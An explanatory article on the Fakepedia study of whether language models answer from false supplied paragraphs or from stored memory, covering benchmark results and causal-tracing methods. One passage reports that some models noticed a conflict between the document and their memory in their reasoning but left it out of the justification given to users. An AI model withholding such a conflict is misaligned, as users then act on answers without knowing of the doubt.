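# Fakepedia: the EPFL study of when language models answer from a text and when from memory

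## Answers from the text and answers from memory

Fakepedia is a collection of encyclopedia-style paragraphs that make false claims, such as that the British Broadcasting Corporation develops macOS or that Paris is in Asia. Researchers use it to study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They give a model one of the paragraphs, ask about the false claim in it, and see whether the answer comes from the paragraph or from what the model learned in training.

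Monea, Peyrard and colleagues introduced Fakepedia, a collection of false paragraphs, in *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2024). The preprint appeared in December 2023, and they presented the paper in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The nine authors, with Giovanni Monea first and Robert West last, worked at EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne), in Grenoble and at Microsoft. Language models are good at both recalling stored facts and picking up new information from a prompt. The researchers wanted to know what a model does when the prompt contradicts a stored fact, and what happens inside the model when it does. They measured how often models followed the false paragraphs, traced the computation behind the answers, and trained a classifier to tell from that computation whether a model would answer from the text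 or from memory.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in the study are transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Tower" may be a single token, while a rarer word like "Eiffel" may take two or three. The model assigns each token position a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

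A layer does not replace the vector at a position but adds to it. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding, attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). If h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the joint output of the layer's attention heads at that position and m(l) the output of its MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of transformed versions of their vectors, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP never looks sideways. It takes the vector at one position, runs it through a wider layer of artificial neurons, and returns a vector of the original size.

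After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". To write a longer reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

This layout already constrains where an answer can come from. Suppose the word "Rome" stands in a paragraph near the start of the prompt. Whatever that word contributes to the answer must travel through attention heads, because nothing else in the network carries information from one position to another. If "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, the model has to get it from its weights, the numbers that training fixed and that no prompt alters. (Earlier research traced such stored facts mainly to the MLPs.)

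### Why retrieval needs a model that prefers the document

A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it learned in training and stores in its weights. This knowledge goes out of date and is hard to correct. Augenstein (2025) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that further training is expensive and that direct edits to single facts tend to disturb others. The context, meaning the text that a user or a program supplies in the prompt, has neither problem because anyone can change it.

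Retrieval-augmented generation exploits this. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coupled a language model to a search system over 21 million short passages of Wikipedia. The search system found passages relevant to a question, and the model used them to write its answer. To show that they could update the system without retraining it, the researchers listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked it who held each office. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly, but only 4 percent of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders and 12 percent of the 2016 leaders.

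Retrieval was motivated by cases where a document conflicts with a fact the model has stored, and it fails in those cases if the model answers from memory. When the document and the stored fact agree, retrieval doesn't change the answer, and when the model has no stored fact, there is nothing for the document to conflict with. A model can still answer from memory after it is given documents. On one standard question set, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This ability is useful when the stored fact is right but a problem when it is out of date.

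Augenstein's group compared artificial test sets with text that search systems really retrieve, and found that conflicts between the text and a model's memory are rare in the retrieved text. So Fakepedia is better seen as a way to test models than as a sample of everyday use. The same group also found that contexts overturn a model's stored answer most easily for facts that never change, and least easily for facts that change often. This is a problem for anyone who uses retrieval to keep a model current, because the facts that change often are the ones that most need updating.

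### Grounded, factual and ungrounded

Monea and colleagues call an answer grounded if it follows from the context and ungrounded if it does not. Either kind of answer can be factual, meaning true in the world, or false.

When a model is given a paragraph that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and is asked which city the tower is in, the answer "Paris" is both grounded and factual, but it doesn't show where the model got it. A model that skipped the paragraph would have given the same answer, and so would a model that had never encountered the Eiffel Tower and relied on the text.

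*Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives some reason for caution about asking a model where it got its answer. After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, the experimenters inserted a true statement containing "Paris" into the document and then asked for the source. The model's report never switched from knowledge to context, so the report is not a check of the answer against the document. It might still accurately reflect how the model arrived at the answer, but testing that requires cases where the source is known independently.

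Now change the paragraph so that it implies the tower stands in Rome. "Rome" is grounded. "Paris" is factual and ungrounded. "Naples" is ungrounded too, although it is neither true nor in the text. It may seem odd to file "Paris" and "Naples" together, since only "Paris" suggests that memory won. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, kept them apart. They counted the share of original answers (p_o, the "Paris" type), of substitute answers (p_s, the "Rome" type) and of all others, and defined a memorization ratio,

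M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

which leaves "Naples" out of the reckoning altogether. The two measures can come apart. A model that answers "Naples" half the time and "Rome" the other half has a memorization ratio of zero and is still ungrounded in half its answers. A low rate of grounded answers is thus no proof of a strong memory; the model may just be confused.

The test needs false texts because only then do the text and the model's memory lead to different answers. The model must also have the true fact in memory, so Monea and colleagues chose their false facts to contradict facts the model had memorized. As a result, a grounded answer in Fakepedia is always untrue, and a factual answer is always ungrounded. A model gets a perfect score by repeating every falsehood it is given, so a high score doesn't mean the model is behaving well.

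Another way to separate the two sources is to make memory useless. *SynthWorlds* (2025) renames people, places and other entities consistently across a whole set of documents, so that the renamed Vancouver is still a city with a person's name. The drop in performance from the real documents to the renamed ones measures how much memory helped. *MemoReason* (2026) takes a similar approach, with fictitious names, numbers and dates. This works well for separating reasoning from recall, but it doesn't test what a model does when a text contradicts its memory, as Fakepedia does, because no model has a stored answer about a city that does not exist.

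### Replies that repeat the claim and deny it

The definitions assume that a reply contains one answer, which is not always true of chat models. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the Fakepedia paragraph on macOS. The model replied that the paragraph was mistaken and that Apple develops the system. Such replies often name the false developer, here the BBC, before rejecting it. A program that searches for "BBC" will wrongly score them as grounded, even though the model's answer is "Apple".

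Dinh Ho and colleagues therefore had another model read every reply in full and label it by a fixed rule. A reply follows the paragraph if it gives the false fact, either outright or as a claim in the document, without denying it or giving the true fact instead. One author relabeled 2,265 replies without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with them almost completely. The rule fits the definition of a grounded answer well. It also counts replies that only report what is in the document without endorsing it, but those replies follow from the context too.

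Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, avoided the problem by offering a multiple choice between the stored answer, the false answer and "Uncertain". This makes the answers easy to count but hides any objection the model might have raised. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) show how much it can hide in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with a false document attached and asked for a short justification. On every dataset but one, the models chose the document's answer most of the time, but only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, where the model follows the document without comment, from flagged adoption, where it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. Both are grounded, but the difference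 matters to a reader who is about to act on the answer.

### Ungrounded answers and hallucinations

An appendix to *A Glitch in the Matrix* distinguishes between ungrounded answers and hallucinations, the usual word for things a language model makes up. It draws on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) illustrate with news summaries in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. A summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the article gives 2019, contradicts its source, so the hallucination is intrinsic. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article contains nothing about this, the hallucination is extrinsic, though the claim may be true.

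Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on what counts as the source. If the source is the paragraph that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) accepts this consequence for a similar case, in which the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model correctly answers 1998. But Ji and colleagues observe that research on question answering mostly takes knowledge of the world as the source. With that source, "Rome", the grounded answer, is a hallucination and "Paris" is not. Of the three answers, only "Naples" is a hallucination under both definitions of the source.

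The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over the years. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence, and research on summaries then extended it to any unsupported statement, correct or not. *HalluLens* (2025) defines intrinsic hallucination relative to the context and extrinsic hallucination relative to the training data, and criticizes two well-known surveys for confusing hallucination with factual error. "Ungrounded" is narrower and more stable because it concerns only whether the answer to the question comes from the context. If a model answers "Rome" and adds an invented height for the tower, the answer is grounded, but the height is an extrinsic hallucination.

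### Swapped names and new paragraphs

Researchers had tested models on false texts before Fakepedia. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes swapping names as the most popular way to make them. Longpre and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, automated the swapping. Their software found the answer to a question in a real passage and replaced it everywhere with another name, usually of the same type. For example, it changed a passage on the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A model given this passage still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought.

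A model that they had trained on a standard question set rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. On questions close to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 percent for the smallest model to at least 50 percent for the largest. The obvious conclusion was that language models rely more on their memory than on the text they are given.

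Swapping a name in a passage leaves the rest unchanged, so a model that gives the original name may still be following the text. Xie and colleagues give the example of a text in which London replaces Washington, D.C. as the capital of the USA but still has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", and most of the text still supports that answer. They then had ChatGPT write new passages in support of the false answers, and the same models that had kept to their remembered answers after the swaps now mostly gave the false ones. With two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on one question set was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4. Since the models were the same under both methods, the difference must come from the passages.

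For Fakepedia, Monea and colleagues had a language model write a new paragraph around each false fact. Dinh Ho and colleagues compared the result with a web text in which a fact had been swapped. The web text calls motor neurons "autonomic" at the first mention but then lists only somatic types. The Fakepedia paragraph on Paris keeps up the Asian theme throughout, with Asian traditions and Asian flair, although it also mentions "European charm" and calls the city the capital of France. A model that answers "Europe" here is therefore contradicting the paragraph's main claim rather than a single stray word. The drawback is that this coherence comes with repetition. A paragraph that keeps repeating its false claim influences a model more strongly than most real documents would, so the rate of grounded answers depends on the writing as well as on the model.

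## The Fakepedia texts and how models answered them

### From true facts to false paragraphs

In *A Glitch in the Matrix*, Monea and colleagues write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (iOS 8, developed by, Apple). They started from ParaRel, an older collection of 27,610 triplets from Wikipedia that comes with sentence templates such as "The headquarter of [X] is in [Y]". They kept only the templates that end in the object and cut the object off, so that a model can answer by finishing the sentence.

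Next, the researchers looked for facts that a model had already learned. They used GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and kept a fact only if the model gave the true object the highest probability as the next token. This left 5,327 triplets. For each one, they listed other objects from the same Wikidata category, so that a city would replace a city, and chose the four that GPT2-XL found least probable. This produced 21,308 counterfactual triplets.

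Using the least probable objects makes it easier to tell whether an answer came from the text. If a model answers "Nintendo" when asked who develops iOS 8, it is unlikely to have misremembered, so the name must come from the text. But some of the false facts are absurd. Monea and colleagues mention historical religious leaders who now belong to another religion, and they did not separate such cases from milder ones, such as a product with the wrong owner. The true facts are also unusually well known, since even a small model from 2019 could recall them.

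GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the paragraphs. The researchers did not publish their prompt because it could also produce false claims about politicians. Three annotators read a random sample of 100 paragraphs and checked whether each one stated and developed the false fact without supporting the true one. In this sample, 79 percent of the paragraphs were correct (95 percent confidence interval 71 to 87 percent). Some paragraphs may not have mentioned the false object. Automatic filters removed such failures and left 6,090 paragraphs. In a second sample of 100, taken after filtering, 97 percent were correct (93 to 100 percent). If the first sample was representative, nearly 17,000 of the original paragraphs were sound, so the filters also removed many good ones.

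### Nintendo's iOS 8 and Yahoo's iPod

The paragraph on iOS 8 calls it "a revolutionary operating system developed by Nintendo" and describes the Nintendo characters, games and apps that come with it. A reader who knew neither company would answer "Nintendo". But the paragraph also describes users connecting their Nintendo devices to iPhones and iPads, and it ends by praising the collaboration between Nintendo and Apple. Although the text presents Apple only as a partner, these mentions could reinforce a model's tendency to answer "Apple".

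A harder version of the collection, Fakepedia-MH (for "multi-hop"), implies the false fact without stating it. One item has a paragraph that presents the system software of Nintendo's Wii U console as a Yahoo product, followed by a sentence saying that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer as that software. The model has to combine the two statements to conclude that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano.

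To make these items, the researchers took a paragraph from the basic set, picked another counterfactual triplet with the same relation and the same false object, and joined the two with a linking sentence from a template. They sampled 5,340 of the 709,565 possible combinations. They did not have annotators check them, reasoning that the quality depends entirely on the original paragraphs and the templates. The linking sentence can also be false, as it is here, since Apple makes the iPod and Nintendo makes the Wii U. A model can therefore miss the grounded answer by failing to combine the two statements or by rejecting either of them.

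### Paragraphs that leave the true answer standing

Other Fakepedia paragraphs also name the true entity alongside the false one, as the iOS 8 paragraph does with Apple. In October 2026 Dinh Ho and colleagues reported that 79 of 1,033 items do this, nearly always in facts about who makes or develops a product. One paragraph describes a collaboration between Boeing and Ferrari, so "Boeing" is still a correct answer. The researchers also found that 7 of 28 items about a person's mother tongue describe only proficiency in a language. In one, a man born and raised in Lima has mastered Korean but is described as a non-native speaker, so a model that names his real mother tongue is being faithful to the text.

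*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar item. Its paragraph introduces Newport County as a football club "based in Newport, Wales" and then places the club's headquarters in Ankara.

Dinh Ho and colleagues found these defects while examining disagreements, after three rounds of automated screening had missed them, so their counts are not estimates for the whole collection. The defects make models look less grounded than they are, because "Boeing" counts as an ungrounded answer even where the text supports it. But the defects are far too rare to explain the lowest scores in the original benchmark.

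### The 2023 benchmark

Monea and colleagues tested nine chat models, counting three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo separately. Each prompt contained a question, the paragraph, and two options, the false object and the true one. The model had to reply "The correct answer is A" or "The correct answer is B". In one condition, the prompt also included an instruction to base the response solely on the context. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options, in case a model favored one letter.

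The table gives the percentage of grounded answers. "Told" means the prompt included the instruction to use only the context. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Fakepedia, told | Fakepedia, not told | Two-hop, told | Two-hop, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 90 | 60 | 49 |
| Zephyr-7B | 58 | 52 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama2-7B | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
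| Llama2-13B | 84 | 70 | 82 | 58 |
| Llama2-70B | 90 | 73 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 61 | 47 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 54 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 50 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo was the surprise at the time. It almost never gave the paragraph's answer unless told to, and even then it did so in only 28 percent of cases.

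The researchers had selected the true facts with GPT2-XL, so they checked that the chat models knew them too by asking the same two-option questions without the paragraph. Llama2-7B chose the true object 94.4 percent of the time, GPT-4 Turbo chose it every time, and the other models chose it at least 97.5 percent of the time. On the two-hop items, the range was 91.9 to 99.9 percent. This test is easy because the wrong option is improbable by design, and recognizing "Apple" next to "Nintendo" takes less knowledge than producing it. In a stricter test, Llama2-7B had to complete the sentence, and the true object was its most likely next token for 95 percent of the basic items.

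### What a low score means

A model that guessed between two options would score about 50 percent, so GPT-4 Turbo's 1 percent shows a strong preference for the true answer rather than confusion. Scores near 50 percent are harder to interpret. A model could get one by guessing, by consistently accepting half of the paragraphs, or by always picking option A, since every question appears in both orders. Monea and colleagues considered guessing as an explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's 50 percent on the two-hop items, but also suggested that the model is more compliant when a task calls for logic.

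Whether preferring the true answer is a fault depends on the prompt. Without the extra instruction, the prompt asks for "the correct answer" to a question about the real world and includes a paragraph that is plainly wrong. Apple does develop iOS 8, so "Apple" is a reasonable answer. GPT-4 Turbo's 1 percent under this prompt is therefore weak evidence that it could not use the context. Its 28 percent with the extra instruction is better evidence of a problem, because the prompt then specified which source to use and the model mostly used the other one.

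The form of the question also matters. In later experiments, Monea and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the paragraph followed by an unfinished sentence and let it write the next token. It gave the grounded answer 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the two-option question without the instruction. The two-option prompt asks for a correct answer and lists the true object as an option, while the unfinished sentence does neither. The model may also differ, because the benchmark used chat models, which have had further training to respond to users, and the completion test may have used the version without that training. Neither number should be taken as the rate at which Llama2-7B answers from its context.

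The two-hop scores stayed low even in the completion format, at 5.5 percent for Llama2-7B and 4.9 percent for GPT2-XL, although GPT2-XL had scored 36.8 percent on the basic items. So the completion format helped only when the paragraph stated the false fact directly.

### Do larger models trust the text less?

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had found that larger models rely more on memory. They placed one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question about the capital of Poland, and larger models answered "Warsaw" more often. They repeated this for 62,992 combinations of country and city. On Fakepedia, the Llama2 models showed the opposite trend. With the instruction in the prompt, their share of grounded answers rose from 22 percent at 7 billion parameters to 84 percent at 13 billion and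 90 percent at 70 billion.

The two findings are compatible. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the smallest Llama2. Their models also differed in which facts they had memorized. As the models grew, they shifted towards memorized answers first for the countries that appear most often in the training data and only later for rarer ones. Part of the effect may be that a small model has not firmly memorized an obscure capital, so no memorized answer competes with the false sentence. Fakepedia largely removes this difference because all of its models had memorized nearly all of the facts.

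The Llama2 results are weak evidence that size makes models more grounded. The series has only three models, most of the change falls between the first two, and the 70-billion model did worse than the 13-billion one on the two-hop items. Training after the initial stage seems to matter at least as much as size. With the instruction, Zephyr-7B scored 34 points lower than Mistral-7B's own chat model, although both were built on the same base model. GPT-3.5 Turbo also followed the paragraphs less often in June 2023 than in March, under the same product name.

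Later tests had similar results. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, gave models school science questions with long texts supporting a false answer, for instance that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, and told them to use only the text. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly without a text, but when given one, it gave the text's answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People did so 95 percent of the time on a subset of the questions. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores on the same questions for more models and suggests that larger models rely more on memory. The Llama 3.1 scores fit this pattern, at 68.5 percent for the model with 8 billion parameters and 55.2 percent for the one with 70 billion. But the two sizes of Gemma 2 tied at 55.7 percent, and the larger of Cohere's two Command R models scored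 slightly higher than the smaller.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may use the context less. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) asked models to write about a topic from a list of supplied sentences and measured how much of each reply followed from the list. For most models the share leveled off at 70 to 75 percent in English, but for the reasoning models o3 and Qwen 3 it reached only about 55 percent. Swapping names to make the sentences false lowered the share for every model, though only by a few points for some. A lower share does not mean that a model rejected the text, because an open-ended reply can add true information that doesn't contradict it.

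### The same paragraphs in 2026

Dinh Ho and colleagues tested three newer chat models on nearly the whole basic set, about 5,890 items. The models received only the paragraph and a sentence to complete, with no instructions or answer options. Llama-3.1-8B followed the paragraph on 46 percent of items, Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 54 percent and Gemma-2-9B on 42 percent. Llama also declined to answer 618 times, while the other two almost never did. Changing the scoring rules moved the rates by up to three points, so the gap between Llama and Gemma is too small to rank them.

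An earlier Mistral-7B had scored 90 percent in the two-option test without the instruction. The model version, the format and the scoring all changed, so these numbers don't show how much each contributed. For these three models, the paragraph alone determines the answer in roughly half the cases. When Dinh Ho and colleagues kept only items for which the model had given a definite answer of its own beforehand, the rates were 41, 53 and 41 percent.

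### How the task decides which source wins

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used the same conflicts in several tasks that call for different sources. In one, the model had to answer only from a passage. In another, it had to answer only from memory, with the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2, added in a later revision, had trouble with both. On the passage-only task, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the two agreed. On the memory-only task, its accuracy fell from 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage to 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8 percent with an implausible one. On both tasks, the model drew on the source it should have ignored. When it only had to copy a sentence from the passage, the conflict made little difference.

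Fakepedia's false facts are improbable by design, so on a task that lets a model answer from memory, the model should follow them less than it would a believable error. The repetitiveness of the paragraphs has the opposite effect, since Sun and colleagues found that merely repeating a passage made models follow it more.

Instructions can have an even larger effect, at least on recent models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films and books. With no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models in the study followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document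 might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 6 percent of cases, Claude in 8, Gemini in 12, Llama 4 Maverick in 51 and DeepSeek V3 in 71.

These figures contrast sharply with GPT-4 Turbo's 1 percent, but the tests are not equivalent. Jeripity Venkata did not restrict the questions to facts the models knew, and without a document they answered only 40 to 62 percent correctly. When a model doesn't know a fact, it has no remembered answer to conflict with the document. But lack of knowledge does not fully explain the results. In a variant where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence on 98 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude on 93 percent. The scoring is a more serious concern. It searched replies for the names, so it might count a reply as following the false sentence even if the reply mentioned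 the false director only to reject him.

The model was less likely to follow the false sentence when it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 84 percent of the time. The effect was mostly limited to well-known subjects, where the rate was 71 percent, compared with 95 percent for obscure ones. Fakepedia consists of facts that GPT2-XL could already recall, so it probably contains many for which models are most likely to keep answering from memory.

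The most recent comparison, by Luo and colleagues in November 2026, again used longer documents. Of their five models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their remembered answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Models that mentioned a conflict were also much more likely to keep the remembered answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave with the answer, so a model can detect a conflict without reporting it to the user.

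## Tracing the computation behind an answer and detecting grounding from it

A model's answer to a Fakepedia question shows whether the model used the text or its memory, but not which parts of the network produced the answer. To find those parts, Monea and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a method other researchers had developed to study how models recall facts.

### Causal tracing and the recall of facts

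In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, by comparing three kinds of run on the same sentence.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
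3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one state, at one layer and one token position, back to its clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carries enough information to bring the answer back. Repeating the third step for every layer and position shows where this information is. The restored state can be the residual stream or only what an MLP or the attention heads add to it.

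Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

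A further experiment tested whether the effect of restoring a state depended on the MLPs. The researchers restored a state but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but holding the attention outputs fixed did not cause a similar loss. From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the end of the sentence. The last subject token is a natural place for the MLPs to add them because it is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name.

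They also changed the weights of a single MLP layer to insert new facts, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test of such edits, GPT2-XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This shows that one MLP layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

### The two changes in MGCT

Monea and colleagues call their version Masked Grouped Causal Tracing (MGCT). "Masked" refers to how the method corrupts the input. They had found that causal tracing results depended heavily on the type and amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the same warning in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to this family of methods, where they note that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. MGCT therefore replaces the subject tokens with a special token that has no meaning as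 a word. For Fakepedia, the researchers used the end-of-text marker.

"Grouped" means that MGCT can restore any set of states together. Restoring one state at a time takes L × K runs for a model with L layers and K token positions, counted from the first subject token because the corruption cannot affect anything before it. For Fakepedia, the researchers restored all layers at one token position in each run, which takes only K runs. This is 48 times fewer for GPT2-XL and 32 times fewer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They did this separately for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Restoring all layers together is faster, but it doesn't show which layers matter.

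They then expressed each result as a share of the probability that the corruption had removed:

effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the word that the model predicted in the clean run, or of its first token if the word has several. For illustration, suppose the probability of "Apple" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoration. Restoration recovers 0.35 of the 0.70 lost to corruption, so the effect is 50 percent. Dividing by the loss makes it possible to average effects over answers that the model gave with very different confidence.

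But the ratio becomes unstable when the corruption barely lowers the probability. If the probability of "Apple" only drops from 0.80 to 0.79, a restored value of 0.80 gives an effect of 100 percent and a restored value of 0.77 gives −200 percent, although the two restored values are only three percentage points apart. A few such cases can distort an average. Grounded answers may be more prone to this, because a paragraph that mentions Nintendo several times could lead a model to answer "Nintendo" even when the product's name is corrupted.

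### MLPs and the last subject token

The researchers traced GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B on the basic Fakepedia paragraphs and compared cases where the model gave a grounded answer with cases where it did not. To combine sentences of different lengths, they sorted the tokens into six groups, made up of the first, middle and last tokens of the subject and of the text that follows it.

MLP effects were high for ungrounded answers, especially at the last subject token. This matches Meng and colleagues' account of recall. A model that answers "Apple" despite the paragraph appears to look up iOS 8 in its MLPs, much as it would without the paragraph. No component stood out for grounded answers. In the first version of the preprint, which used the original LLaMA instead of Llama2-7B, many token positions had high effects whether or not the answer was grounded.

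In GPT2-XL, the last token of the prompt often had the largest effect. For the residual stream, this follows from the method, because restoring all layers at that token also restores the final vector, and therefore the clean answer, whether it came from the text or from memory.

Monea and colleagues took the lack of a dominant component as a sign that grounding is more distributed than recall, but the trace alone cannot settle this. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring an answer back, not whether the model needs it. If an answer depends on two states together, restoring either one alone does nothing, and both look unimportant. The trace would therefore also show no dominant component if grounding depended on a few parts that only work together.

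### Why the comparison is only a correlation

In each restored run, the researchers change one set of states and leave everything else alone, so the change in probability is an effect of those states. The comparison between grounded and ungrounded answers is observational, because the researchers sorted the cases by how the model had answered. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the relation, the length of the name or how convincing the paragraph is.

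Subjects are probably better known when a model answers from memory than when it answers from the text. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four models a false sentence based on a ParaRel fact and then asked about the same subject. For all four, the subjects that the model answered about from memory were significantly more common in The Pile, a large collection of training text, than those for which it repeated the false sentence. If the same is true of Fakepedia, a high MLP effect may partly reflect a well-known subject.

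The trace also follows a different word in each case, "Apple" when the answer is ungrounded and "Nintendo" when it is grounded. A model could look up Apple in its MLPs both times, with the paragraph overriding the result only in the grounded case, and a trace of "Nintendo" would not reveal that lookup. Tracing both words on every prompt would better test whether recall is weaker when the answer is grounded.

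The ungrounded group can also include answers that are neither in the text nor true, so not every answer in it reflects successful recall.

### How much depends on the method

A few months before the Fakepedia preprint, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the way a trace is set up can change its result considerably. They compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one of the same length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced the familiar peak in GPT2-XL's MLPs, around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise.

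Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike anything in training and so disturbs more than the fact in question. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the model, with a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain attention heads normally placed 58 percent of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they placed 26 percent on it and 21 percent on the other name. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

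MGCT only partly follows their recommendation. It replaces noise with a real token, but a row of end-of-text markers in the middle of a sentence is not normal text either. In GPT-2's training data, this marker separates unrelated documents, so it may also weaken the connection to earlier text, including the paragraph. Using another product's name instead would avoid this problem.

MGCT restores several MLP layers together, which Zhang and Nanda advise doing with care. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of three, five and ten neighboring MLP layers and found that the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the peak of the layers' summed separate effects. Restoring several layers together may also block corrupted information from passing between them, or the layers may do something together that none can do alone. Monea and colleagues knew that separate effects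 do not sum to the joint effect, and they gave this as a reason to measure groups directly. That is a fair defense as long as the result is read as an effect of all the MLPs at a position, not as evidence that any one of them is important.

The choice of measure may matter most for the main finding. Using swaps, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability. The ratio fell to 1.22 when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. MGCT measures probability, so it may exaggerate the importance of the last subject token.

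This alone would not create a difference between grounded and ungrounded answers, since both are measured the same way, but the two groups may start from different probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Dividing by the total drop corrects for the size of the drop but not for this nonlinearity.

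### A classifier built on the traces

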